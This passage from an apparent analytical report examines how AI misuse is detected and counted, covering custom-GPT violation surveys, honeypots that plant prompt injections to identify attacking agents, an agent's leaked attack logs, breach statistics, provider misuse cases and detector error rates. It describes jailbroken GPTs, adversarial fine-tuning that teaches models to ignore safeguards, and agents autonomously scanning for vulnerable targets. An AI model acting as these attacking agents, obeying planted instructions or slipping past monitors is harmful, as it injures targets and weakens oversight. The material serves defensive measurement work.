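A public marketplace is easier to search systematically. GPTracker monitored the custom GPTs in OpenAI's store by entering the 10,000 most common English words into the store's search box every two weeks (Shen, Shen and colleagues, *GPTRACKER*). It gathered 755,297 custom GPTs between March and October 2024.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions against OpenAI's rules and flagged 3,166 GPTs. Two of the researchers then reviewed every flagged GPT, agreed in 85.66% of cases and kept only those that both considered violations. This left 2,051, or about one in 370 of the collection. The other 1,115 flags were mostly false alarms. They amount to 0.15% of the GPTs not confirmed as violations but 35% of all flags, so the manual check was necessary.

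The researchers tested the model on 459 GPTs that they had labelled by hand. It caught 83.1% of the violations, and 74.1% of its flags were correct. However, they had drawn all 459 from GPTs that the model had already scored at 0.5 or higher out of 1. Violations with lower scores could not count as misses, so the model probably caught less than 83.1% of violations across the whole store.

Shen and colleagues also checked 120 GPTs that the model had classified as harmless and found no violations. With a sample that small, the true share of violations among them could be as high as 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean about 18,500 missed violations across the collection, nine times as many as the researchers found. A search for the word "jailbreak" turned up four that the model had missed.

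The researchers could not test every GPT through automated conversations. OpenAI limits how many messages an account can send, so sending even one prompt to each GPT would have taken four to six years. They therefore talked only to the 1,314 GPTs they had already identified as violations, mainly to see how those GPTs worked. A GPT that hid its purpose would have gone undetected unless it linked to a suspicious website. A separate check of links found 446 GPTs that displayed malicious domains, including a set that advertised a trading platform and led to a phishing site.

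OpenAI's rules also prohibit much more than misuse. Only 148 of the 2,051 violations fell under malware. The 338 listed under economic harm included sports-betting advisers, and many of the 544 listed under fraud promised to disguise AI-written text, which is more useful to students than to criminals. One such tool was the most popular of all the violations, with about 300,000 conversations.

The researchers reported 1,804 of the GPTs to OpenAI on 11 September 2024, and the company removed 1,316 of them within two weeks. Only five builders in the study put up a new version after OpenAI had taken one down. One of them brought back "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]" three days later as "Vortex GPT".

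## Evidence gathered from the targets of attacks

Victims and the investigators they hire see the damage from attacks, and they can see attacks that no AI company can, including those made with open-weight models on private machines. But an email, a program or an intrusion seldom shows whether a model helped with it, so for most recorded attacks, nobody can reliably tell whether a model was involved.

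### How investigators can tell

A fake invoice in good English may come from a model, a fluent criminal or an old template. After a break-in, the victim's computers may hold a list of the intruder's commands, but a command looks the same whether a person typed it or an AI agent sent it. Incident responders at the security research group Cisco Talos (2026) first documented an attacker's use of a specific AI tool in a phishing campaign in early 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. The tool was Softr, a service that builds web applications with AI.

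Investigators who conclude that an attacker used a model may have direct evidence, such as the attacker's conversations with the model. They may instead have inferred the model's use from the style of the code or text, or they may be relying on an assertion, often the attacker's own.

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case investigated by its publisher, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The intruder got in through a public interface and took over the victim's stored passwords and cloud accounts in less than ten hours. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 that AI agents had been involved. This claim is weak evidence on its own, because an extortionist gains from seeming unstoppable. Unit 42 was also highly confident that a model had written the attacker's custom scripts, based on the look of the scripts' user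 interface. That is better evidence, but a person can have a model write a script and then carry out the attack by hand.

The strongest evidence was simultaneous calls to several AI agents, along with files the agents had used to pass information to one another. The attacker had stolen the keys to the victim's cloud AI service and was running models there at the victim's expense. This may be why investigators found so much evidence, since an attacker who ran the models elsewhere would have left less of it.

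Unit 42 estimates that human teams would have needed about two weeks to do the same damage. This is an expert judgement made without a comparison group, and Unit 42 sells a defence against such attacks. A person also set the agents' goals and made the important decisions.

Inference from style can also miss cases, because an attacker can edit the model's text or ask for a different style. A lack of suspicious signs is therefore weak evidence that no model was used, and counting only the attacks that look machine-made would leave out an unknown number of others that used a model.

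### Decoys that look for agents

Unlike an ordinary victim, the owner of a honeypot, or decoy server, decides what an intruder will find there. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, used this advantage to look for AI agents among the attackers who constantly probe the internet. They set up honeypots at ten internet addresses in various countries and gave some of them sensitive-sounding names, including one suggesting a government defence project. Visitors could log in through SSH, a standard way of controlling a computer remotely.

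The researchers had to distinguish agents from people and from ordinary bots, which run a fixed script. They planted instructions in the login message, in the output of common commands and in files. One instruction was to enter a meaningless command, and another was to name the first US president. A fixed script would ignore these, but a curious person might comply, so the researchers also measured how quickly each visitor responded. In their own tests, agents running GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. The researchers could not have relied on speed alone, because most ordinary bots were just as fast.

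In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 interaction attempts and eight possible AI agents. That is about one possible agent per million attempts, but it is not the share of attackers who used agents, because one bot can make thousands of attempts. At least one of the eight detections was doubtful. That visitor followed the planted instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. Another visitor passed both tests, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds.

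The count could also be too low, since the test missed any agent that ignored the planted instructions. The decoys could attract only attackers looking for exposed servers, and they could not detect a person getting advice from a chatbot. Most importantly, the figure was published in January 2025 and is nearly two years old. It is a useful record of how rare autonomous attackers seemed before capable agents became widely available, but it is weak evidence about 2026.

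Planted instructions have since become a poor way to identify a model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested a published injection that asked five current models to identify themselves. None of the 30 runs produced a model's real name. The researchers then used a different kind of decoy, which requires the attacker to provide that information to get something it is seeking.

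One of these decoys is a server that appears to hold passwords and keys for electricity substations. The visitor must enter the name of its model to open a session, and must also write short texts, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, to get the keys. The same five models gave their real names in 14 of 15 runs.

Agents often give several names, including those of retired models. In 32% of the runs in the main evaluation, the agent gave at least one false name. The system therefore takes the first plausible name that is not on a list of common false ones. If there is none, it compares how often short sequences of letters appear in the agent's writing and in samples from known models. Together, the two steps picked the right model out of 15 candidates about 90% of the time.

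Most of that accuracy came from the names, which alone identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. The writing alone identified it in 36% to 54%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. When the researchers told six of the models to give a false name, the accuracy of the name-based method fell from 95% to 8%, while that of the writing-based method fell only from 81% to 77%. Identifying models by their writing was easier here than it would be in the field, because the researchers already had samples from all six models doing the same kind of work.

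Pasquini and colleagues also tried to identify the harness, the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools. Harnesses differ in small technical ways. For example, some stop waiting for a slow reply sooner than others, and some hide part of a password before passing it to the model. Using a decoy designed to reveal these differences, the researchers correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

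These accuracies come from laboratory tests in which the researchers had started every attacking agent themselves. The 90% therefore measures how often the system could name a model when they already knew that an agent was attacking. It does not measure what share of attackers on the internet use agents. The tests also covered few proprietary models, because the most capable ones refused the attack tasks. A small deployment on the internet has recorded some real attempts, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The laboratory tests had included neither that model nor that harness. But Pasquini and colleagues call these findings "sparse" and give no total. Agents may also recognise decoys and avoid them, which would lower any count from a larger deployment.

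### When the attacker's own files leak

In one of the clearest cases, an agent's mistake revealed which model was behind an attack. In July 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders to an agent through Telegram. The agent ran on DeepSeek's model, inside an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. While following one of these orders, it started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed the attacker's whole workspace to the internet, including target lists, attack scripts and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that the researchers could read the instructions the attacker was giving to the models.

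Logs of one session from May show the agent working without further recorded instructions. It first looked for servers running a program with a known flaw. It found one vulnerable server, but the server's settings prevented the attack, and the agent decided the program was not used widely enough to be worth more effort. It then compared ten families of products and chose a more popular one, which an internet search found on 25,209 systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, checked the version on roughly 40 and found three that were vulnerable. It failed to break into any of them because the part of the program it needed to reach was behind a login.

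The same attacker also ran campaigns by hand, and these did succeed. The attacker stole data from three organisations and gained the ability to run commands on 11 other systems.

The recovered logs give no sign that the agent carried out the three data thefts, and its own attacks all failed. This person should be included in a tally of attackers who use AI, but the thefts can't be assumed to be harm done with AI. Anyone compiling cases therefore has to decide whether to count attackers who use models or attacks in which a model did part of the work, and to record the harm accordingly. Unit 42 argues that the agent came close, since less carefully configured targets would have been vulnerable. That is plausible, although the agent chose its own targets and still did not find a vulnerable one.

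Without the leak, investigators would probably never have known about DeepSeek. The agent used publicly available attack code, so its visits would have looked much like any other probe to its targets. Even the leaked files were incomplete. The attacker had also set up OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but had limited what it stored, and Unit 42 recovered none of its conversations. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign.

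JadePuffer, also reported that July, was supposedly a ransomware operation performed entirely by an LLM. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) calls it the first documented case. The paper mentions it in one sentence of a short history of AI hacking, which also includes an autonomous attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance, and does not discuss how investigators ruled out a human operator.

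It is hard to establish from the victim's side that an AI agent carried out an attack entirely on its own. Traces on a compromised machine might show that a model chose every command, but they are much less likely to show who rented the attacker's servers, gave the agent its goal or was waiting for the ransom. The first documented case may also not be the first, since victims of an earlier one may have mistaken the agent for a fast and well-organised gang.

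### What Verizon's breach figures count

A large collection of breaches might show how common AI-assisted attacks are, if the investigators had recorded whether each attacker used a model. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, of which over 22,000 were confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement agencies, insurers and companies that investigate break-ins, supplied the incident data.

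The report also includes detailed figures from Anthropic on attackers' use of AI. These describe 793 Claude users whom the company had acted against, apparently in an earlier version of the 832-account dataset that Guru and colleagues later published. The report's two sets of figures count different things.

| Finding in Verizon's report | Whose data | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| 31% exploitation of software flaws, 16% phishing, 13% abuse of stolen credentials | Verizon's contributors | How intruders first got in, with or without AI |
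| Median of 15 attack techniques | Anthropic | Techniques for which each of the 793 users sought help |
| 44% phishing, 32% exploitation of software flaws | Anthropic | Methods of getting in for which those users sought help |
| Less than 2.5% rare techniques | Anthropic | Observed techniques with no more than one known malicious program that uses them |

Verizon notes that phishing was the method of breaking in that Anthropic's banned users most often sought help with, yet its share of the breaches in Verizon's own data has barely changed in the past few years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data. It adds that the data exclude fraud against individuals, where the effect could be different.

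The suggestion is reasonable, but phishing's share would also have stayed level if phishing and all other breaches had grown at the same pace. The report counted a record number of breaches, but that total depends partly on who contributes data, so it cannot show whether this happened. To measure a success rate, Verizon would also need to know how many phishing attempts failed.

Verizon's researchers ask whether an organisation under attack could tell that the attacker was using AI. Their report does not estimate the share of breaches in which attackers used it, but a figure for that share was circulating within days of the report's publication.

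Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) added to the confusion by presenting the 15 techniques as a finding about "the median threat actor" without saying that it applied to banned Claude users. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that 31% of breaches start with attackers exploiting software flaws "in an AI world", and that AI was shortening the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

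Verizon's 31% figure is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker had ever used a model. The news site Hackread then claimed in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches. Thailand's computer emergency response team made the same claim in the title of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 22 May, three days after the press release.

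### Collections of incidents

Researchers who compile AI incidents often have to rely on news reports. Journalists choose stories that are new, visible or about somebody famous, so even a collection of accurate reports partly reflects what editors found interesting. A deepfake of a politician may lead to dozens of articles, while a fake invoice from a gang that has already sent a thousand leads to none. Coverage can also fall as a type of misuse becomes common, because it is no longer news.

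Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared incident records with expert opinion. OWASP publishes guidance on software security, and its Top 10 ranks the main security risks of applications built on language models. Both researchers lead work on the list. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Lambros and Wilson ranked the same risks by how often they occurred in 6,639 incident records, which three language models had sorted into categories. Of these records, 6,297 came from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, a collection of mostly news summaries about AI harms and controversies.

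The experts ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data. They ranked "weaponized LLM abuse", the category closest to misuse, seventeenth, but it came eighth in the incident data, with 863 incidents. Overall, the two rankings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57) on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The experts were ranking importance, and a rare attack can be important, so it does not follow that they worry too much about prompt injection and too little about misuse. Lambros and Wilson suggest that successful prompt injections seldom reach public databases because developers defend against them. Experts may have ranked weaponised abuse low because the list is for people who build applications, and a criminal's use of a working model is not a flaw in the application.

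The figure of 863 is an even less reliable guide to misuse. Lambros and Wilson attribute it to a broad definition that includes disinformation, deepfakes and other synthetic media. But if all 863 are among the labelled records, at least 521 must come from the vulnerability databases, because AIAAIC supplied only 342 records in total. Entries in those databases normally describe weaknesses that somebody could exploit, and they do not show that anyone used a language model to attack a victim.

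Some of these records may be in the wrong category. The sorting method behind the ranking put every incident into one of the 20 categories, but the single reviewer who checked a sample found that about 38% of it belonged in none of them. The reviewer also overruled the category that the language models had agreed on in 553 of 1,200 cases. Lambros and Wilson corrected their ranking for such errors as far as they could, but they had no direct measure of label accuracy for the news-based records, where deepfakes and disinformation mostly appear.

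The correction for missed incidents is also uncertain. In 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson could not measure what share of the relevant news-based incidents their method found, so they started by assuming it was about 1%. Applied directly, that assumption would turn one recorded incident into about a hundred. This helps explain why the estimated ranks are so imprecise. Weaponised abuse could plausibly rank anywhere from third to fifteenth, and prompt injection anywhere from fourth to eighteenth.

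### Complaints that mention AI

Police complaints can include attacks that never reach the news. In the FBI's latest annual report, 803 phishing and spoofing complaints mentioned AI. These made up 0.4% of all phishing and spoofing complaints but about 5% of the losses. Their average loss was about $12,800, compared with $1,100 for the rest.

This could mean that scammers make much more money when they use AI. It could also mean that people who lose a lot of money describe the crime in more detail, or that victims are most likely to notice AI in elaborate frauds. A father who sends money after hearing his daughter's cloned voice may discover the trick as soon as he phones her, but victims of AI-written text rarely get such a clue.

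Complaint counts therefore probably include more cases of cloned voices and fake videos than of AI-written text, even if scammers use models far more often for text. The true number of cases could be lower than 803, because some people may blame AI for a message that a person wrote or a voice that an actor imitated. If the number of complaints rises next year, scammers may be using AI more, or the public may have become quicker to suspect it.

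## Why hidden and dispersed misuse escapes detection

Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used a model. Providers can read the requests but may not know what the user wants the answers for. They may also see only part of the work, or see it under an innocent customer's name. They can't see how an attacker uses a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. Investigators need time to piece such cases together, so figures for recent months leave out some misuse that has already happened.

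### Research that could protect people or harm them

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The applicants wanted to study changes that would help the virus spread and evade the immune system. Biologists call this gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger properties. It can help vaccine designers but can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

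In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described this case and four others that were also hard to judge. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two more researchers worked on venoms and toxins, which can yield painkillers as well as poisons. One of them told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in progress reports. Someone hiding weapons work would do that, but so might a scientist protecting unpublished results.

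Anthropic banned the accounts without claiming that any of these scientists meant harm. In the two toxin cases, it said it banned the users for breaking its rules on which countries may use Claude. It could establish that without knowing what the research was for.

Even the user may not know that their work serves a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A scientist in that position could answer every question about the project honestly and still mislead the model's provider.

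This makes such cases difficult to count. None of the five is a confirmed case if misuse requires an intention to harm people, but all five are if it includes evading a provider's controls to do risky research. The choice of definition would matter even more in a larger audit. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm.

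Blocking everything that resembles the few dangerous efforts would also block harmless work. If, for illustration, seven of the 35 efforts were dangerous, a rule that stopped all 35 would interrupt 28 harmless projects. Anthropic already restricts a wide range of biology questions on its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5. It has concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, where it can check users' accounts and institutions and keep some record of their activity.

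A vaccine researcher at a large university might lose only some time to paperwork under such a scheme. A researcher at a new or little-known laboratory could have trouble proving that the work is legitimate, and some researchers will not want a company to keep records of their unpublished research. Anthropic gives no estimate of how much legitimate work its restrictions have delayed or prevented, so the burden on researchers is as uncertain as the number of dangerous projects.

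### Work spread over conversations, accounts and companies

A China-based studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found Claude playing more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange.

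The studio also hired real people for tasks Claude could not do, such as live video calls. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers, and an image model made pictures for the profiles. Each provider therefore saw activity that could have been innocent. Anthropic recognised the fraud only by looking at the whole operation, and then told the other companies how their models had been used.

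Misuse is also hard to detect when the work is divided among conversations. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles over many sessions, so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, as thousands of office workers do. The manager's briefings to a director showed that the purpose was to get around European trade controls. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that automatic monitors are poor at locating harm spread over many innocuous steps.

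Counting accounts does not establish how much misuse occurred, because the total depends on which accounts qualify. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of apparently freelance developers in Russia who were building software for a swarm of attack drones, but eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. The total would therefore be one if only accounts that sought help with weapons were counted, and nine if every account linked to weapons developers were included.

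Providers can investigate connections between their own accounts, but they have much less evidence when users move to another company's model. In October 2025 OpenAI described how Stop News, the Russian influence operation that had returned after a ban, made some of its videos. The operators had ChatGPT write a script, then divided it into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each piece, apparently to use with another model. OpenAI found matching videos on TikTok but could not tell which service had made them. That service's staff would probably have seen requests for short news clips, with little sign of a propaganda campaign.

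In another case from the same collection, Chinese-language users who wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT also researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. Its February 2026 collection describes a user who spread pro-Russian articles in Africa and asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI reports that the user also had ChatGPT alter an image that seemed to come from Gemini, and that the image then appeared at the top of a Facebook page about Kenya.

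In all three cases OpenAI suspected a second model because of what users had typed or pasted into ChatGPT. Users who keep their tools separate would give no such clue, so the known cases probably understate how common it is to use more than one model. But adding the companies' reports together can count one operation twice, as it would for the actor that both Anthropic and OpenAI have banned.

### When the account belongs to someone else

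During a series of break-ins, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole several companies' API keys. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. By Anthropic's account, they broke into a French retail chain, probed a digital identity platform and continued an earlier attack on a nonprofit. Anthropic's systems attributed all this activity to the customer who owned the key.

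To detect a stolen key, somebody has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed. That may be easy if a firm that normally summarises contracts starts scanning networks at night. It is harder if the key belongs to a security company that scans networks every day, or if the thief makes only a small share of the requests. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys throughout a month-long campaign, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' owners.

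Resellers also make misuse harder to detect. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application belonged to a relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Counting accounts would treat those customers as one user. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers had dozens of customers and used a service under which the provider does not keep the content of conversations. Businesses have good reasons to want such a service, but it leaves investigators with little to read.

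Users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be affiliated with the Chinese military, asked whether a person under camera surveillance in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. In a survey, this customer would report using Kimi, but the conversation was in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot easily check its accusation because Anthropic holds the records.

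Attackers can also take over a model that someone else is running. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that attackers built to take control of exposed models and use them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. If the owner runs the model privately, the only record of its misuse may be on the owner's machine.

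### Models that no provider can watch

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids providers. For a long time this meant accepting a weaker model. When the US standards agency NIST tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it failed in all 41 attempts to write the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

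Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much closer to the leading models. Moonshot released it in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company first removed hacking material from the training data. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without this precaution (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). Removing the material therefore lowered the score by only about a tenth.

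AISI then compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts access to. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos in two. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi succeeded once on a harder version and Mythos never did. These numbers are too small to tell which model is better, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

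AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. On narrower hacking tasks earlier in 2026, it found gaps of four and five months, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. If the gap stays this small, attackers will be able to privately run models with today's closely monitored capabilities within a year.

A model's size still limits who can run it on their own hardware. K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each it needs about 1,500 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A government or a well-funded gang could buy the hardware, while a lone criminal would have to rent it or use a smaller model. A company that rents out computers knows who its customer is and how busy the machines are, but it doesn't normally read what the customer types into a model.

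Companies that distribute models online also see very little of how people use them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safety features. The company can count downloads and remove a model, as it did with one marketed for cyberattacks, but it cannot see what people do with the copies they have downloaded.

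Researchers who study criminal forums mostly see what sellers want them to see. Leaked source code from one service that sold "hacker AI" showed that it was an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instructed to pretend it had no restrictions. It answered questions by summarising public articles. The advertised scanning tools and malware generator did not exist, according to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026). About 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid. Without the leak, a researcher would have known only what the advertisement claimed.

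Providers occasionally learn about a private model when someone who uses it also uses theirs. Anthropic banned a user in China who was developing software to plan attacks on air defences and had connected it to a model on an internal network. The OpenAI user behind the campaign against Japan's prime minister wrote that teams in one Chinese province had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this. If these people had used only their private models, neither company would have had anything to report.

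### Why recent months look quiet

Anthropic's investigators began looking into the chikungunya platform in May 2026, and a report made the case public in September. The report also covers activity that the company had disrupted as early as December 2025. Even when an investigation is quick, months can pass before a case becomes public.

Other cases take years to explain. In August 2023, a false obituary of Jie Lijian, a Chinese dissident who was still alive, spread online with pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America reported the hoax that October. OpenAI described the hoax's apparent connection to Chinese law enforcement only in February 2026, after the user working on the Japanese campaign had mentioned it in a request to ChatGPT. The hoax may not have involved a model, but a campaign that did could remain unexplained for as long.

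Delayed detection distorts trends even when the misuse itself does not change. Suppose that 100 operations begin every quarter and that investigators eventually find 60 of them: 20 in the quarter they begin, 25 in the next and 15 in the one after. A report at the end of the year would show 60 operations that began in the first quarter, 60 in the second, 45 in the third and 20 in the fourth.

| Quarter in which the operation began | Actual operations | Found by the end of the year |
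|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 |
| Second | 100 | 60 |
| Third | 100 | 45 |
| Fourth | 100 | 20 |

Misuse would seem to have fallen by two thirds. Even if the number of operations had doubled in the fourth quarter, the report would show 40 for that quarter, still fewer than for the first. Such figures also make new models look safer than they are, because investigators have had less time to find misuse of them.

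### Does monitoring move misuse elsewhere?

Some people who lose access to one model try another. The developers of the chikungunya platform changed it to send requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, which interrupted the platform's access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The virus research continued, and Claude later helped edit some of the results.

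In the bird flu researcher's case, by contrast, Anthropic's classifiers kept the work on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among its weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help they gave was clerical. The researcher therefore got less help and remained where Anthropic could see the conversations. Restrictions can be worthwhile even when the user carries on, if the alternative is much worse.

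The campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal, but this is weaker evidence of displacement than it appears. If the teams were already experimenting with private models, the refusal may have changed very little. OpenAI also learned that the campaign had gone ahead only because the user came back. It would not have found out if it had banned the user straight after the refusal, so a quick ban can prevent a company from learning what a user does next.

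Many attackers also went to great trouble to keep using Claude, stealing keys, paying resellers and opening new accounts after bans. One group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. Attackers would have had little reason to do this if a free, downloadable model had worked as well. Forum members who switched to open-weight models also found them slower and less useful. However, most of this evidence comes from before November 2026, when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public. Attackers now give up less by moving to a private model than they did before then.

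The known cases are also a skewed sample, because providers can describe people who come back or who use a second model alongside the first, but not those who leave for a private model and never return. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many of the users it bans go elsewhere. When a provider tightens its monitoring and then detects less misuse, some users may have given up, some may have moved and others may have become better at hiding. The provider cannot tell from its own figures how many did each. Monitoring probably discourages casual offenders and drives some determined ones to other models, but nobody yet knows in what proportion.

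### Who could see what

Other observers could in principle notice some of the misuse that leaves a provider's platform. The table shows the most that each observer could normally see. A hosting company is one that distributes model files or rents out computers. A target is anyone an attacker tries to harm, and a victim is anyone who suffers a loss, including the owner of a stolen key. Providers can see more of the first three forms of misuse than anyone else can, but none of the fourth.

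| Form of misuse | Provider | Hosting company | Forum researcher | Target | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with an ambiguous purpose | The requests, but not the purpose | Nothing | Little, unless users discuss the work | Nothing before an attack | The harm, but not the requests |
| Work divided among several companies' models | Its own part | Downloads, if one of the models is open-weight | Advice on which models to use | The finished message or attack | The loss, but seldom the models |
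| Stolen or resold access | Requests under someone else's name | Rented servers, but not the stolen account | Offers to sell access | The attack, but not whose account it used | Unexpected charges, if the victim owns the key |
| An open-weight model on a private machine | Nothing | Downloads or rented computers, but not the prompts | Advice, boasts and advertisements | The attack, sometimes with traces that identify the model | The loss, but seldom the model |

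## Estimating the extent of misuse from imperfect detection

Even a provider with complete logs doesn't know how much misuse they contain. Its detectors miss some cases and flag innocent customers, and its staff have time to read only a small part of what the detectors flag. Epidemiologists and wildlife biologists have similar problems when they count infections or fish, and their methods also work for misuse. But these methods require accurate figures for how often the detector is wrong, which are very hard to obtain when misuse is rare.

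### Most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested a detector for one narrow kind of abuse. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can pick examples that look harmless individually but together teach the model to ignore its safeguards. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, inspected the examples, questioned the model before and after fine-tuning, and gave each job a risk score from 0 to 10. With the cut-off at a score of 9, it flagged the model in 56.2% of 160 audits of eight malicious fine-tuned models and in 1% of 100 audits of five harmless ones.

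Egler and colleagues did not design the auditor for ordinary conversations, but as an illustration, suppose a detector with the same two rates scans a million of them.

| True prevalence | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,620 | 4,380 | 9,900 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 9,990 | 5.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 56 | 44 | 9,999 | 0.6% |

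At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, reviewers would read about 19 flagged conversations for every real case. At 1 in 10,000, they would read about 180. Between those two rows, misuse falls by 90%, but a provider that tracked only its flags would see them fall by 5%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is based on one false alarm in 100 audits. If those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.03% to 5.4%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the share of correct flags could therefore be from about 1% to nearly 70%. The audits also covered the same five harmless models repeatedly, so they provide less information than audits of 100 separate jobs would. Allowing no false alarms reduced the auditor's detection rate from 56.2% to 6.2%.

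The 56.2% is also an average over eight kinds of attack. The auditor did worst on the attack whose training data consisted only of number sequences produced by a misaligned model. Its sensitivity in practice would depend on which attacks people chose, and attackers who knew about the auditor would presumably choose the ones it misses. Some of the auditor's high scores for harmless jobs were justified, because ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

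Providers can reduce false alarms by having a second system check what the first one flags, but the second system also discards real cases. Anthropic uses this approach when it monitors its own staff's use of its models for signs of model misbehavior. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also lost most of the true positives. Suppose a second stage cut the false positives in the table by the same factor and lost half of the real cases the first stage had flagged. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, about a third of the remaining flags would be correct, up from 0.6%, but the two stages together would miss 72% of the misuse. That may be acceptable for a team that wants cases to investigate, but it leaves more of the misuse undetected when the aim is to estimate the total.

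### Correcting the flagged share

If a provider knows both error rates, it can work backwards from the flags to the true prevalence. Some of the flags are misuse that the detector caught, and the rest are false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

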